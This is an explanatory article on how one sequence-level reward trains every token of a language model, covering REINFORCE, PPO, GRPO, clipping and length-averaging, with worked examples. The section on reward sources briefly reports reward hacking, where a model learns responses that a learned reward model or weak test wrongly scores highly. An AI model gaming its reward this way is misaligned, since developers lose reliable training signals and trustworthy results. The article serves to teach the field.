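# How one reward for a whole sequence trains every token of a language model

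## What does it mean to reward a whole sequence at once?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, some procedure scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A response may run to thousands of tokens, including long stretches of planning and calculation, but it usually gets a single score, called a sequence-level reward. That score sets the direction of the update for every token in the response.

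Rewarding a whole sequence at once is convenient because a developer only needs a way to judge the result, not the steps that led to it. However, the reward doesn't identify which steps mattered.

### Writing and training, token by token

At each step, the model takes the prompt and the text it has generated so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, then the step repeats. After "I will sort the", a model might give "list" a probability of 0.7 and "numbers" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over tens of thousands of other tokens. Generation stops when the software draws a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

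In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is the language model. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, applies the other terms to a model that reasons through a problem in one go: the situation, or state, is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives only at the end. A trajectory is one complete sampled response, including its reasoning, any tool calls and the final answer. Some models work as agents that also run commands, open web pages or call other software. Their trajectories span many turns, with tool output in between.

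The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 make a response with probability 0.36. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is how the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, yₜ its t-th token, y₍<t₎ the tokens before that one, and π the policy. Each term of the sum corresponds to one token. An algorithm therefore makes a response more likely by changing the probabilities of its tokens, even when it has only a score for the whole response.

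Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the training loop as sampling responses to a batch of prompts, scoring them, and changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each sampled token, the algorithm works out which change to the parameters would make that token more likely in that place, then multiplies the change by a number derived from the score. A positive number makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a number further from zero means a larger change. Because the probabilities at each position add up to 1, making one token less likely makes others more likely. The loop then repeats with fresh samples from the changed model, often for thousands of batches.

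A model learning to predict existing text is given the next token at every position, whereas a model learning from a reward gets only a score for what it wrote. If a response containing the word "numbers" scores badly, the score doesn't show whether "list" would have done better, or whether "numbers" affected the result at all.

### Where the score comes from

Scores can come from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a response and returns a number. For each prompt, developers collect two responses and a judgement about which is better, then train the network to score the preferred one higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgements, but a language model can also make them. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that they trained their helpfulness reward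 model on 66,000 pairs of responses, after an earlier DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times. For safety, they trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

The other source is a program that checks the result. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for this. A checking function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct, or 0 otherwise. This works only where a program can check correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions with an entry in a database, and games with a win or a loss. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues had the model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as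 inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, they compiled the code and ran it against test cases. They added a second reward, with equal weight, for placing the reasoning between the required tags. A "single score" can thus combine several rewards, which the developers add up before the update, and the tokens share the total.

The choice between the two sources depends largely on how easily the language model can exploit them. A learned reward model sometimes gives bad responses high scores, and training then pushes the language model towards those responses, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen this happen in large-scale training. In the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards for general tasks, but only in the last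 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

Verifiable rewards are more reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names only one remaining failure, a solution that passes the check without being correct, for instance because the tests are weak. A checker can also reject a correct answer written in a form its author did not expect. Even a perfect answer checker would not check the reasoning, so a response whose errors cancel out to give the right answer earns the full reward, while a sound derivation with a slip in the last line earns none.

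### Baseline, advantage and penalty

Algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the raw score. The baseline is the reward expected before the outcome is known, so the difference estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The algorithm then multiplies each token's update by this estimate.

In Lambert's example, a reward model gives two responses rewards of 3 and 1. The baseline is their average, 2, so the first response has an advantage of +1 and the second has −1. Every token gets the advantage of the response it belongs to. The update therefore makes the second response's tokens less likely, even though its reward was positive.

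A penalty, then, is a reward below the baseline, whatever the sign of the reward. Pass-or-fail scoring shows this well. Suppose that the model writes 16 responses to a programming problem, the number that Guo and colleagues sampled for each question, and that a response earns 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them. Take the average of the 16 as the baseline:

| Responses that pass | Baseline | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
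|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0 | no passes | 0 |
| 4 of 16 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 12 of 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 | no fails |

A score of zero punishes only if the average is above zero. When every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the reward changes nothing. The same happens when every response passes. In between, the size of the penalty depends on how well the model usually does: a failure on a problem that it mostly solves counts for three times as much here as a failure on a problem that it mostly gets wrong. (Some algorithms also rescale these numbers, which changes their size but not their sign.)

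Without the baseline, 0/1 scoring would never directly lower the probability of a failed response, because its update would be multiplied by zero. Failed responses would lose probability only as a side effect of passing responses gaining it. Averaged over many samples, updates with and without the baseline move the model in the same direction, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response being scored. Lambert explains that the baseline reduces the variance, which is how much an update from a small sample strays from that average.

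The simplest baseline is the average reward over the batch or a running average over recent batches. Another is the prediction of a critic, a second network trained to predict the final reward from a partial response. The critic's prediction can differ at each position, so the advantage can vary from token to token even though the reward is still a single number.

### Which token was responsible?

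The following response is an invented example. The task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, the middle value once the numbers are in order, and to give its result on the list 3, 1, 4, 2. The correct result is 2.5. In this example, 12 of the 16 sampled responses passed and this one failed, so its advantage is −0.75.

| Line | What the model wrote | Part it plays | Advantage of each token |
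|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will sort the list and take the middle value. | plan, correct | −0.75 |
| 2 | For an even length I will average the two middle values. | plan, correct | −0.75 |
| 3 | Here is the function: | routine text | −0.75 |
| 4 | `def median(nums):` | routine code | −0.75 |
| 5 | `s = sorted(nums)` | carries out the plan | −0.75 |
| 6 | `n = len(s)` | routine code | −0.75 |
| 7 | `if n % 2 == 1: return s[n // 2]` | correct for odd lengths | −0.75 |
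| 8 | `return (s[n // 2] + s[n // 2 + 1]) / 2` | the decisive mistake | −0.75 |
| 9 | For 3, 1, 4, 2 the sorted list is 1, 2, 3, 4. | correct | −0.75 |
| 10 | The function returns 3.5. | wrong answer | −0.75 |

Python counts positions from zero, so the two middle values in a sorted list of four are at positions 1 and 2. Line 8 takes positions 2 and 3, which hold the values 3 and 4. Only a few tokens in that line are wrong; it should have used `n // 2 - 1` and `n // 2`. The answer in line 10 is wrong, but it is what the faulty function returns. The plan in lines 1 and 2 was right, but all ten lines get the same reward.

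The credit assignment problem is working out which choices in a trajectory were responsible for its reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, gives nearly the same definition. A program that learns chess from wins and losses alone has to connect one result with dozens of moves, and researchers were already discussing that difficulty in the early 1960s. The simplest approach is to give every action in the trajectory the full final result, as happened with our median function. The survey classes this as a Monte Carlo method.

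Whether giving every token the same advantage is a flaw depends on what counts as an action. In one view Lambert describes, the whole response is a single action with a single reward. The question of what each token deserved doesn't arise, and copying the advantage to every token is just how the software carries out the update. In the other view, each token is its own action, so it makes sense to ask whether line 1 deserved its −0.75. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount rewards that arrive long after an action, which would make the reward count less for early tokens, but developers of language models almost always switch discounting off. The reward is for the complete response, and Lambert sees no principled reason to count early tokens for less. In the median function, discounting would have reduced the penalty on the plan, which was sound, but it would equally reduce the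 penalty on a bad plan that ruined everything after it.

Real sequences can be much longer than ten lines. Zhang puts a typical trajectory at about 500 tokens for easy school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 tokens on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. When training an earlier version of that model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues first capped responses at 32,768 tokens and later doubled the limit to 65,536. According to Zhang, agents' trajectories routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, over ten to a hundred or more turns. In one set-up for repairing software, an agent averaged around 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the software agent's training gets at most one bit for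 about every 131,000 tokens.

Zhang calls the uniform score a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories, and suggests that it works because only a few decisions in a piece of reasoning are critical. Zhang argues this without counting those decisions, though later experiments on uncertain tokens are relevant to the claim. The survey is more pessimistic about agents, because a single wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

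Yet training with one score per response works. Guo and colleagues raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 edition of the same competition by rewarding only the final answer and the format. If the update taught the model that every token of a failed response was equally bad, the model would probably lose sound plans and ordinary grammar along with its mistakes. The plan in lines 1 and 2 probably also appears in many of the 12 responses that passed, where its tokens get +0.25, but the faulty index in line 8 probably does not. Giving every token in a response the same score may therefore not have the same overall effect on each token.

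## How do REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO turn one score into an update for each token?

REINFORCE, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are three algorithms for training a model on rewards. For one sampled response, each of them computes an update of the same general form:

update = Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

As before, yₜ is the t-th token, sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before yₜ, and π is the policy. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase the quantity after it fastest. The weight wₜ comes from the score, and its sign determines whether the token becomes more or less likely.

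The algorithms differ in how they compute wₜ. REINFORCE uses one weight for the whole response. PPO uses a critic to compute a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO has no critic and computes one advantage per response. In PPO and GRPO, clipping and averaging can then change a token's weight.

### REINFORCE

Ronald Williams introduced REINFORCE in 1992. The quantity to increase is the expected reward J, which is the reward R(y) of every possible response y times its probability, added up:

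J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible responses to a prompt x. REINFORCE gets round the problem with the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns the gradient of J into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

∇J = average of R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

A handful of sampled responses then gives an estimate. Because log π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, the gradient splits into one term per token. After subtracting a baseline b, the estimate from a single response is

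Σₜ (R − b) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

Every token in a response has the same weight, R − b. For the failed median function, one of 16 sampled responses, that weight was −0.75. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), for example, uses a version of REINFORCE whose sum covers the whole chain of thought and the final answer.

A baseline that averages all 16 rewards has a small defect: each response contributes to the number it is compared with. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, avoided this by using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, an estimator from 2019 that goes by the name RLOO. For response i out of k responses to the same prompt, the baseline is the average reward of the others:

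bᵢ = (1 / (k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

For the failed median function, the other 15 responses include 12 passes, so the baseline is 0.8 and the weight is −0.8. For a response that passed, the other 15 include 11 passes, so the baseline is 0.733 and the weight is +0.267. As Lambert explains, leaving out a response's own reward makes the baseline independent of that response, which keeps the estimate exactly right on average. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the leave-one-out weight always equals the ordinary one times k/(k − 1), here 16/15. A developer can cancel this constant factor by changing the learning rate, so the practical difference is small.

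### PPO gives each token its own advantage

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The tokens in a sequence share the final reward, but the critic's predictions give each token its own advantage.

Write V(sₜ) for the reward that the critic predicts just before token t. Once the model has written the token, the critic makes a new prediction, V(sₜ₊₁). The change between the two, plus any reward that arrived at that token, is the prediction error:

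δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

With a sequence-level reward R, the reward rₜ at token t is zero except at the last token, where it is R. V is zero after the last token because there is nothing left to predict. The discount γ is almost always 1 for language models.

A single prediction error could already serve as the advantage, but then the token's weight would depend entirely on two outputs of a critic that may be wrong. Adding the next error gives a longer estimate in which the prediction between them cancels:

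δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ)

Longer sums rely less on the critic and more on the rewards that actually followed. However, they also vary more from one sample to the next, because they include the luck of all the later tokens. Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), averages the estimates of every length, with a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ on the estimate that adds k errors. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The error l steps ahead, δₜ₊ₗ, appears in every estimate that adds more than l errors, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. The average therefore simplifies to

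Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

When γ and λ are both 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is Aₜ = R − V(sₜ). This looks like REINFORCE with a baseline, except that the baseline changes from token to token. When λ is 0, only the token's own prediction error remains.

The median function example shows the difference. Suppose each part of the response is one step and a critic made the invented predictions below. The reward was 0.

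| Part of the response | Prediction before | Prediction after | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 | −0.75 |
| Routine code | 0.85 | 0.90 | +0.05 | −0.85 |
| The faulty index | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| The worked example and wrong answer | 0.10 | none left | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With λ at 1, the tokens after the mistake get little blame because the critic already predicted a failure by then, but the sound plan still gets an advantage of −0.75. With λ at 0, the plan gets a small positive advantage and almost all the blame falls on the faulty index. This only works if the critic lowers its prediction at the wrong index, in the middle of a line of code. If it had kept predicting 0.9 until the tests failed, nearly all the blame in the λ = 0 column would have fallen on the final tokens.

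Intermediate values of λ have very different effects in short and long responses. At λ = 0.95, the last prediction error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. At 1,000 steps, the weight is about 5 × 10⁻²³. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces the value 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where the accumulated rewards vary a lot, and recommends λ = 1 for training the critic on long chains of reasoning. With a lower value such as 0.95, tokens early in a long response get practically nothing from the final reward. Their advantages then come from small changes in the critic's predictions for nearby tokens, which helps only if those predictions are good.

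Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human preferences with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Each reduction in λ lowered the reward the model reached. They argue this is because a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the estimates vary less than they would for an untrained policy, and reducing that variation further isn't worth accepting the critic's errors.

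They then removed the critic altogether. On a summarisation task, GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against reference summaries. PPO won 67.6% of these comparisons, REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline 70.7%, and the leave-one-out version with four samples per prompt 77.9%. On a dialogue task with the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between leave-one-out and PPO was much larger, 64.1% against 32.0%, but there the PPO model's replies averaged only about 17 tokens, against 61 for leave-one-out. The PPO run may simply have gone wrong. All the responses were also short by the standards of reasoning models, so the result doesn't settle whether a critic is worth having over 20,000 tokens. (Some later methods replace the critic's predictions with estimates from extra samples.)

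### A small reward at every token

Training from human feedback usually adds a second source of differences between tokens. The developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model π_ref, and charge the policy for drifting away from it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, describes the standard arrangement in PPO, in which each token's reward includes a penalty of

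−β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ) )

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With β at 0.04, the penalty would subtract about 0.028 from the reward for a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and add about 0.028 for one that is half as likely. The reward model's score is added only at the last token, on top of that token's penalty.

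The KL penalty differs from token to token, but it measures only how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, not whether a token helped solve the task. It is meant to keep the policy producing the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that checks answers isn't limited to certain kinds of text, and they leave the penalty out. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off.

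### GRPO compares responses with each other

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and because usually only the last token gets a score, it is hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

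Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

All the tokens of response i get the advantage Aᵢ. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but a group of eight is easier to follow. Suppose that two of the eight answers are correct and earn 1, while six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. (This is the population formula, which divides by 8. Dividing by 7 instead would give slightly smaller advantages.)

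| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages of the two correct responses sum to +3.46, and those of the six wrong ones sum to −3.46. A plan that appears in one correct response and three wrong ones would get +1.73 once and −0.58 three times, for a total of almost exactly zero.

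Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each question counts, and two papers describe the effect in opposite ways. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, write that GRPO gives such questions less weight than those of moderate difficulty. Both can be right, because the first compares weights with and without the division, while the second compares questions with each other under GRPO. With the division, the positive advantages add up to 2.65 for a question with one correct answer in eight and to 4 for a question with four correct, so the harder question counts for less. Without the division, the totals would be 0.875 and 2. The division therefore raises the harder question's weight from 44% to 66% of the other's.

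Samineni and colleagues argue that if the shared advantage gives every token of a correct response one fixed positive weight and every token of a wrong response one fixed negative weight, GRPO is close to supervised learning on the model's own responses. Each round trains the model towards the correct responses and away from the wrong ones. On a set of school mathematics problems and an arithmetic puzzle, they found that iterative supervised training with both kinds of response performed about as well as GRPO. The similarity is in how the update treats the tokens of one response. The data still come from the changing model, as in reinforcement learning generally.

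### When clipping removes a token

Sampling long responses is slow, so developers often use one batch of responses for several updates. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO keep track of this with a ratio for each token, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ)

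Training then tries to increase the following quantity for each token, where A is the advantage:

min( ρₜ A, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. ε is often 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2. When the minimum is the clipped term, it is a constant with zero gradient, so the token contributes nothing to the update.

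| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | token stays in | token stays in | token drops out |
| Negative advantage | token drops out | token stays in | token stays in |

A token stops contributing to the updates only after its probability has moved past the limit in the direction its advantage pushes it. Suppose two tokens in one of the six wrong answers both had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled them, and both have an advantage of −0.58. After a few updates, the first has fallen to 0.39 and the second to 0.45. Their ratios are 0.78 and 0.90, so only the first is past the limit, and further updates on this batch push down only the second. If the first had instead risen to 0.65, for example as a side effect of updates to other tokens, it would still be pushed down.

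Clipping limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it mainly restricts increases for unlikely tokens. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches a ratio of 1.2 at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 1. *DAPO* (2025) describes a widely used variant of GRPO that therefore sets separate limits, usually 0.2 below 1 and 0.28 above it. The token that starts at 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 before clipping stops it from contributing to the update. According to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), this extra room helps to keep the model's choices from becoming too similar.

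How often clipping happens depends on how much the model changes between sampling and updating. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples, so every ratio was 1 and nothing was clipped. At a ratio of 1, the gradient of ρₜ is ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ), and apart from the KL term the GRPO update becomes a REINFORCE update with a rescaled weight. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping applied less than 5% of the time in their experiments on human preferences, and that switching it off slightly improved the results. A variant called GSPO computes one ratio for the whole response and clips all its tokens together. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GSPO clips a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does.

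### How averaging spreads a penalty

The algorithm still has to combine the terms for all the tokens in all the responses. The original version of GRPO first averages over the tokens within each response and then over the G responses:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i. Dividing by Tᵢ splits the advantage among the tokens instead of giving each the full amount. Each token's share of the −0.58 is −0.00115 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens, and a tenth of that, −0.000115, in one of 5,000 tokens.

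Liu and colleagues argue that this distorts training. Tokens get a larger push in short correct answers and a smaller penalty in long wrong ones, so the model learns to write short correct answers and long wrong ones. The REINFORCE gradient is a plain sum over tokens, with no division by response length or standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), omits the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its response.

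PPO software already had the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked divided by response length. They suspect programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer in both runs. With GRPO they kept growing even after the reward had begun to level off, while with Dr. GRPO the growth was limited and wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter. Accuracy was similar. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also lengthened during training, and part of that growth may have come from the averaging rule rather than better reasoning, though it is unclear how much. Its wrong answers were longer than its right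 ones, at about 8,200 characters against 5,000, but Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions lead to both longer answers and more wrong ones.

The bias can also favour shorter responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* notes that the bias should shorten responses when most are correct and lengthen them when most are wrong, but considers the effect fairly small in ordinary GRPO because correct and wrong responses roughly balance in each step. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a bias towards shorter outputs in a model that finds objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

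DAPO's solution is to average once over all the tokens in the group:

J = (1 / ΣᵢTᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ )

Here ε_low and ε_high are the two clipping limits. With this average, each token in a long wrong answer gets the same penalty as each token in a short one, but the long answer as a whole now counts for more. DAPO also skips prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since their advantages are zero, and penalizes responses that exceed the length limit.

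Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyse this imbalance in *Balanced Aggregation* and propose a compromise. Their method averages over all the tokens in the correct responses and, separately, over all the tokens in the wrong ones, then weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. The table applies the three rules to the group of eight, assuming the two correct answers and three of the wrong ones have 500 tokens each and the other three wrong ones have 5,000 each. Weights per token are in millionths, before any clipping.

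| Averaging rule | Token in a correct answer | Token in a short wrong answer | Token in a long wrong answer | All correct answers | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response first (GRPO) | +433 | −144 | −14 | +0.43 | −0.43 |
| Over all tokens (DAPO) | +99 | −33 | −33 | +0.10 | −0.54 |
| Correct and wrong separately (Huang and colleagues) | +433 | −26 | −26 | +0.43 | −0.43 |

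Under DAPO's rule, the wrong answers here have more than five times the total weight of the correct ones, only because they contain more tokens. Huang and colleagues call this a bias, but it is not one under the REINFORCE derivation, because a plain sum over tokens also gives long responses more terms. Dr. GRPO weights correct and wrong answers in the same proportions as DAPO. But an update that is correct on average can still be unstable in practice. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review, notes that Dr. GRPO's smaller biases come with higher variance.

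Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on two models, with 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and two sets of mathematics problems. After training on one set, the smaller model averaged 44.8% accuracy across six benchmarks with GRPO's rule, 43.6% with DAPO's and 47.0% with theirs. Their rule had the highest final accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and problem set. DAPO's rule did relatively better on the larger model, whose responses varied more in length, and GRPO's did relatively better on the smaller one, where the gap in length between right and wrong answers was wider. That pattern has exceptions, though, and most of the differences are between one and three percentage points. Huang and colleagues give no figures for how much repeated runs would vary. The choice of averaging rule probably affects response length and training stability more than accuracy.

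## Does the same score teach every token the same thing?

Within a single response, the same score teaches every token nearly the same thing, because REINFORCE and GRPO multiply every token's update by the same number. But over many responses, a token that tends to lead to success gets more positive weights than one that tends to lead to failure, and the positive and negative weights on a token that makes no difference cancel out. Averaged over everything the model could write next, the shared score becomes a separate score for each token.

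### The average update for one token

Suppose the model has written the context s and is about to choose the next token. Write V(s) for the average final reward of all responses that continue from s, and Q(s, a) for the average final reward of those whose next token is a. The token's advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the median example, 75% of responses pass and the baseline is 0.75, so a passing response has a weight of +0.25 and a failing one has a weight of −0.75. Suppose every response opens with one of two plans, and treat each plan as a single token.

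| Opening | Probability | Pass rate | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the list first | 0.8 | 85% | 0.85 × 0.25 − 0.15 × 0.75 = +0.10 |
| Look for the middle value without sorting | 0.2 | 35% | 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.65 × 0.75 = −0.40 |

In the failed response, the plan to sort had a weight of −0.75. Over many responses, its weight averages +0.10, which is its advantage, 0.85 − 0.75. Choosing between "I will" and "Let me" presumably leaves the pass rate at 75%, so either phrase gets +0.25 three-quarters of the time and −0.75 the rest, which averages to zero.

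The general proof is short. Responses that pass through s and continue with a have an average reward of Q(s, a), so with a baseline b the average update at s is

Σₐ π(a | s) (Q(s, a) − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Adding the same constant c to the weight of every possible token at s changes nothing on average:

Σₐ π(a | s) c ∇ log π(a | s) = c Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = 0

The first equality uses the identity behind REINFORCE, π ∇ log π = ∇π. The sum is then zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters are. The baseline is a constant of this kind, so V(s) can take its place:

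Σₐ π(a | s) A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)

The average update is therefore the same as if the algorithm had weighted each token by its true advantage. If every option at s leads to the same average reward, all the advantages are zero and so is the average update.

Later in a response, a token's average weight can differ from its advantage without affecting this result. Suppose 90% of responses that reach the index in line 8 of the median function pass, but only 10% of those with the faulty index do. The faulty index then has an average weight of 0.10 − 0.75 = −0.65 and an advantage of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The correct index's average weight is also 0.15 above its advantage, so the difference cancels out.

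The proof requires responses from the current model and a baseline that doesn't depend on the token. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) gives a version of the proof that needs only one response, provided the developer fixes the baseline beforehand and the prompts, checker and environment don't change with the model's parameters. GRPO's group average slightly violates the baseline condition, but as the comparison with the leave-one-out baseline showed, this only rescales the update by a constant.

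An identity in Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, a paper on giving credit to single tokens, leads to the same result by another route. Each token's advantage is the change in expected reward when the model writes it, so the advantages along a response add up to the final reward minus the starting value:

Σₜ Aₜ = R − V(s₁)

In the earlier PPO example, if the critic's predictions were right, the advantages were +0.10 for the plan, +0.05 for the routine code, −0.80 for the faulty index and −0.10 for the ending. These add up to −0.75, the weight that REINFORCE gave to every token. Each token's weight therefore includes the advantages of earlier and later tokens as well as its own. The earlier advantages are already fixed when the model chooses the token, so they act as a baseline. The later ones average to zero whichever token the model chooses, because they measure departures from the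 reward expected at that point. On average, only the token's own advantage remains. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the other tokens' contributions "aliased credit" and treats them as noise.

### How much noise the shared score adds

In a simple example, a response consists of 1,000 choices, each between two options. One choice determines the reward, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one. The other 999 don't affect it. Each choice has its own adjustable number, and every option starts with a probability of 0.5.

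With a baseline of 0.5, a response's advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. The gradient for each choice is +0.5 if the model picked the first option and −0.5 if it picked the second. If the first option is the right one for the decisive choice, picking it gives 0.5 × 0.5 and picking the other gives −0.5 × −0.5, so the decisive choice gets +0.25 from every response, including the failures. An irrelevant choice gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

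After 100 responses from the same model, the decisive choice has accumulated 25 units. An irrelevant choice typically ends up √100 × 0.25 = 2.5 units from zero, in either direction, because its random steps partly cancel. But the 999 irrelevant choices together form a vector of length √999 × 2.5, or about 79.

| Responses | Decisive choice | A typical irrelevant choice | All 999 irrelevant choices |
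|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 25 | 2.5 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 7.9 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 790 |

After one response, every choice has moved by the same amount, so nothing distinguishes the decisive one. After 100, the decisive choice stands out clearly from any single irrelevant one, but most of the update is still noise. The useful part becomes as large as the noise only after about 1,000 responses. With exact advantages for each token, the irrelevant choices would have stayed at zero, and the decisive one would still have accumulated 25 units after 100 responses. Finer credit would therefore reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the average update without changing that average.

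In this example the noise does little harm. If the algorithm multiplies the totals after 100 responses by 0.1 and adds them to the adjustable numbers, the probability of the right option in the decisive choice rises from 50% to 92%. In a typical irrelevant choice, an option's probability shifts only to 56% or 44%, which doesn't affect the reward. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its tokens, so noise from irrelevant tokens can also change the probabilities of relevant ones.

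*The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) links this kind of noise to training runs that collapse. The noise in the summed gradients grows with sequence length like a random walk, and the same uncertain outcome multiplies every term. In the paper's experiments, models often learned well for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and accuracy fell. The proposed remedy keeps the single final reward but gives each position its own baseline, chosen to reduce the noise. With four responses per prompt, it matched the performance of groups of 32. This is good evidence that noise is a large part of the problem with a shared score, although the improvement came from better baselines and not from identifying which tokens mattered.

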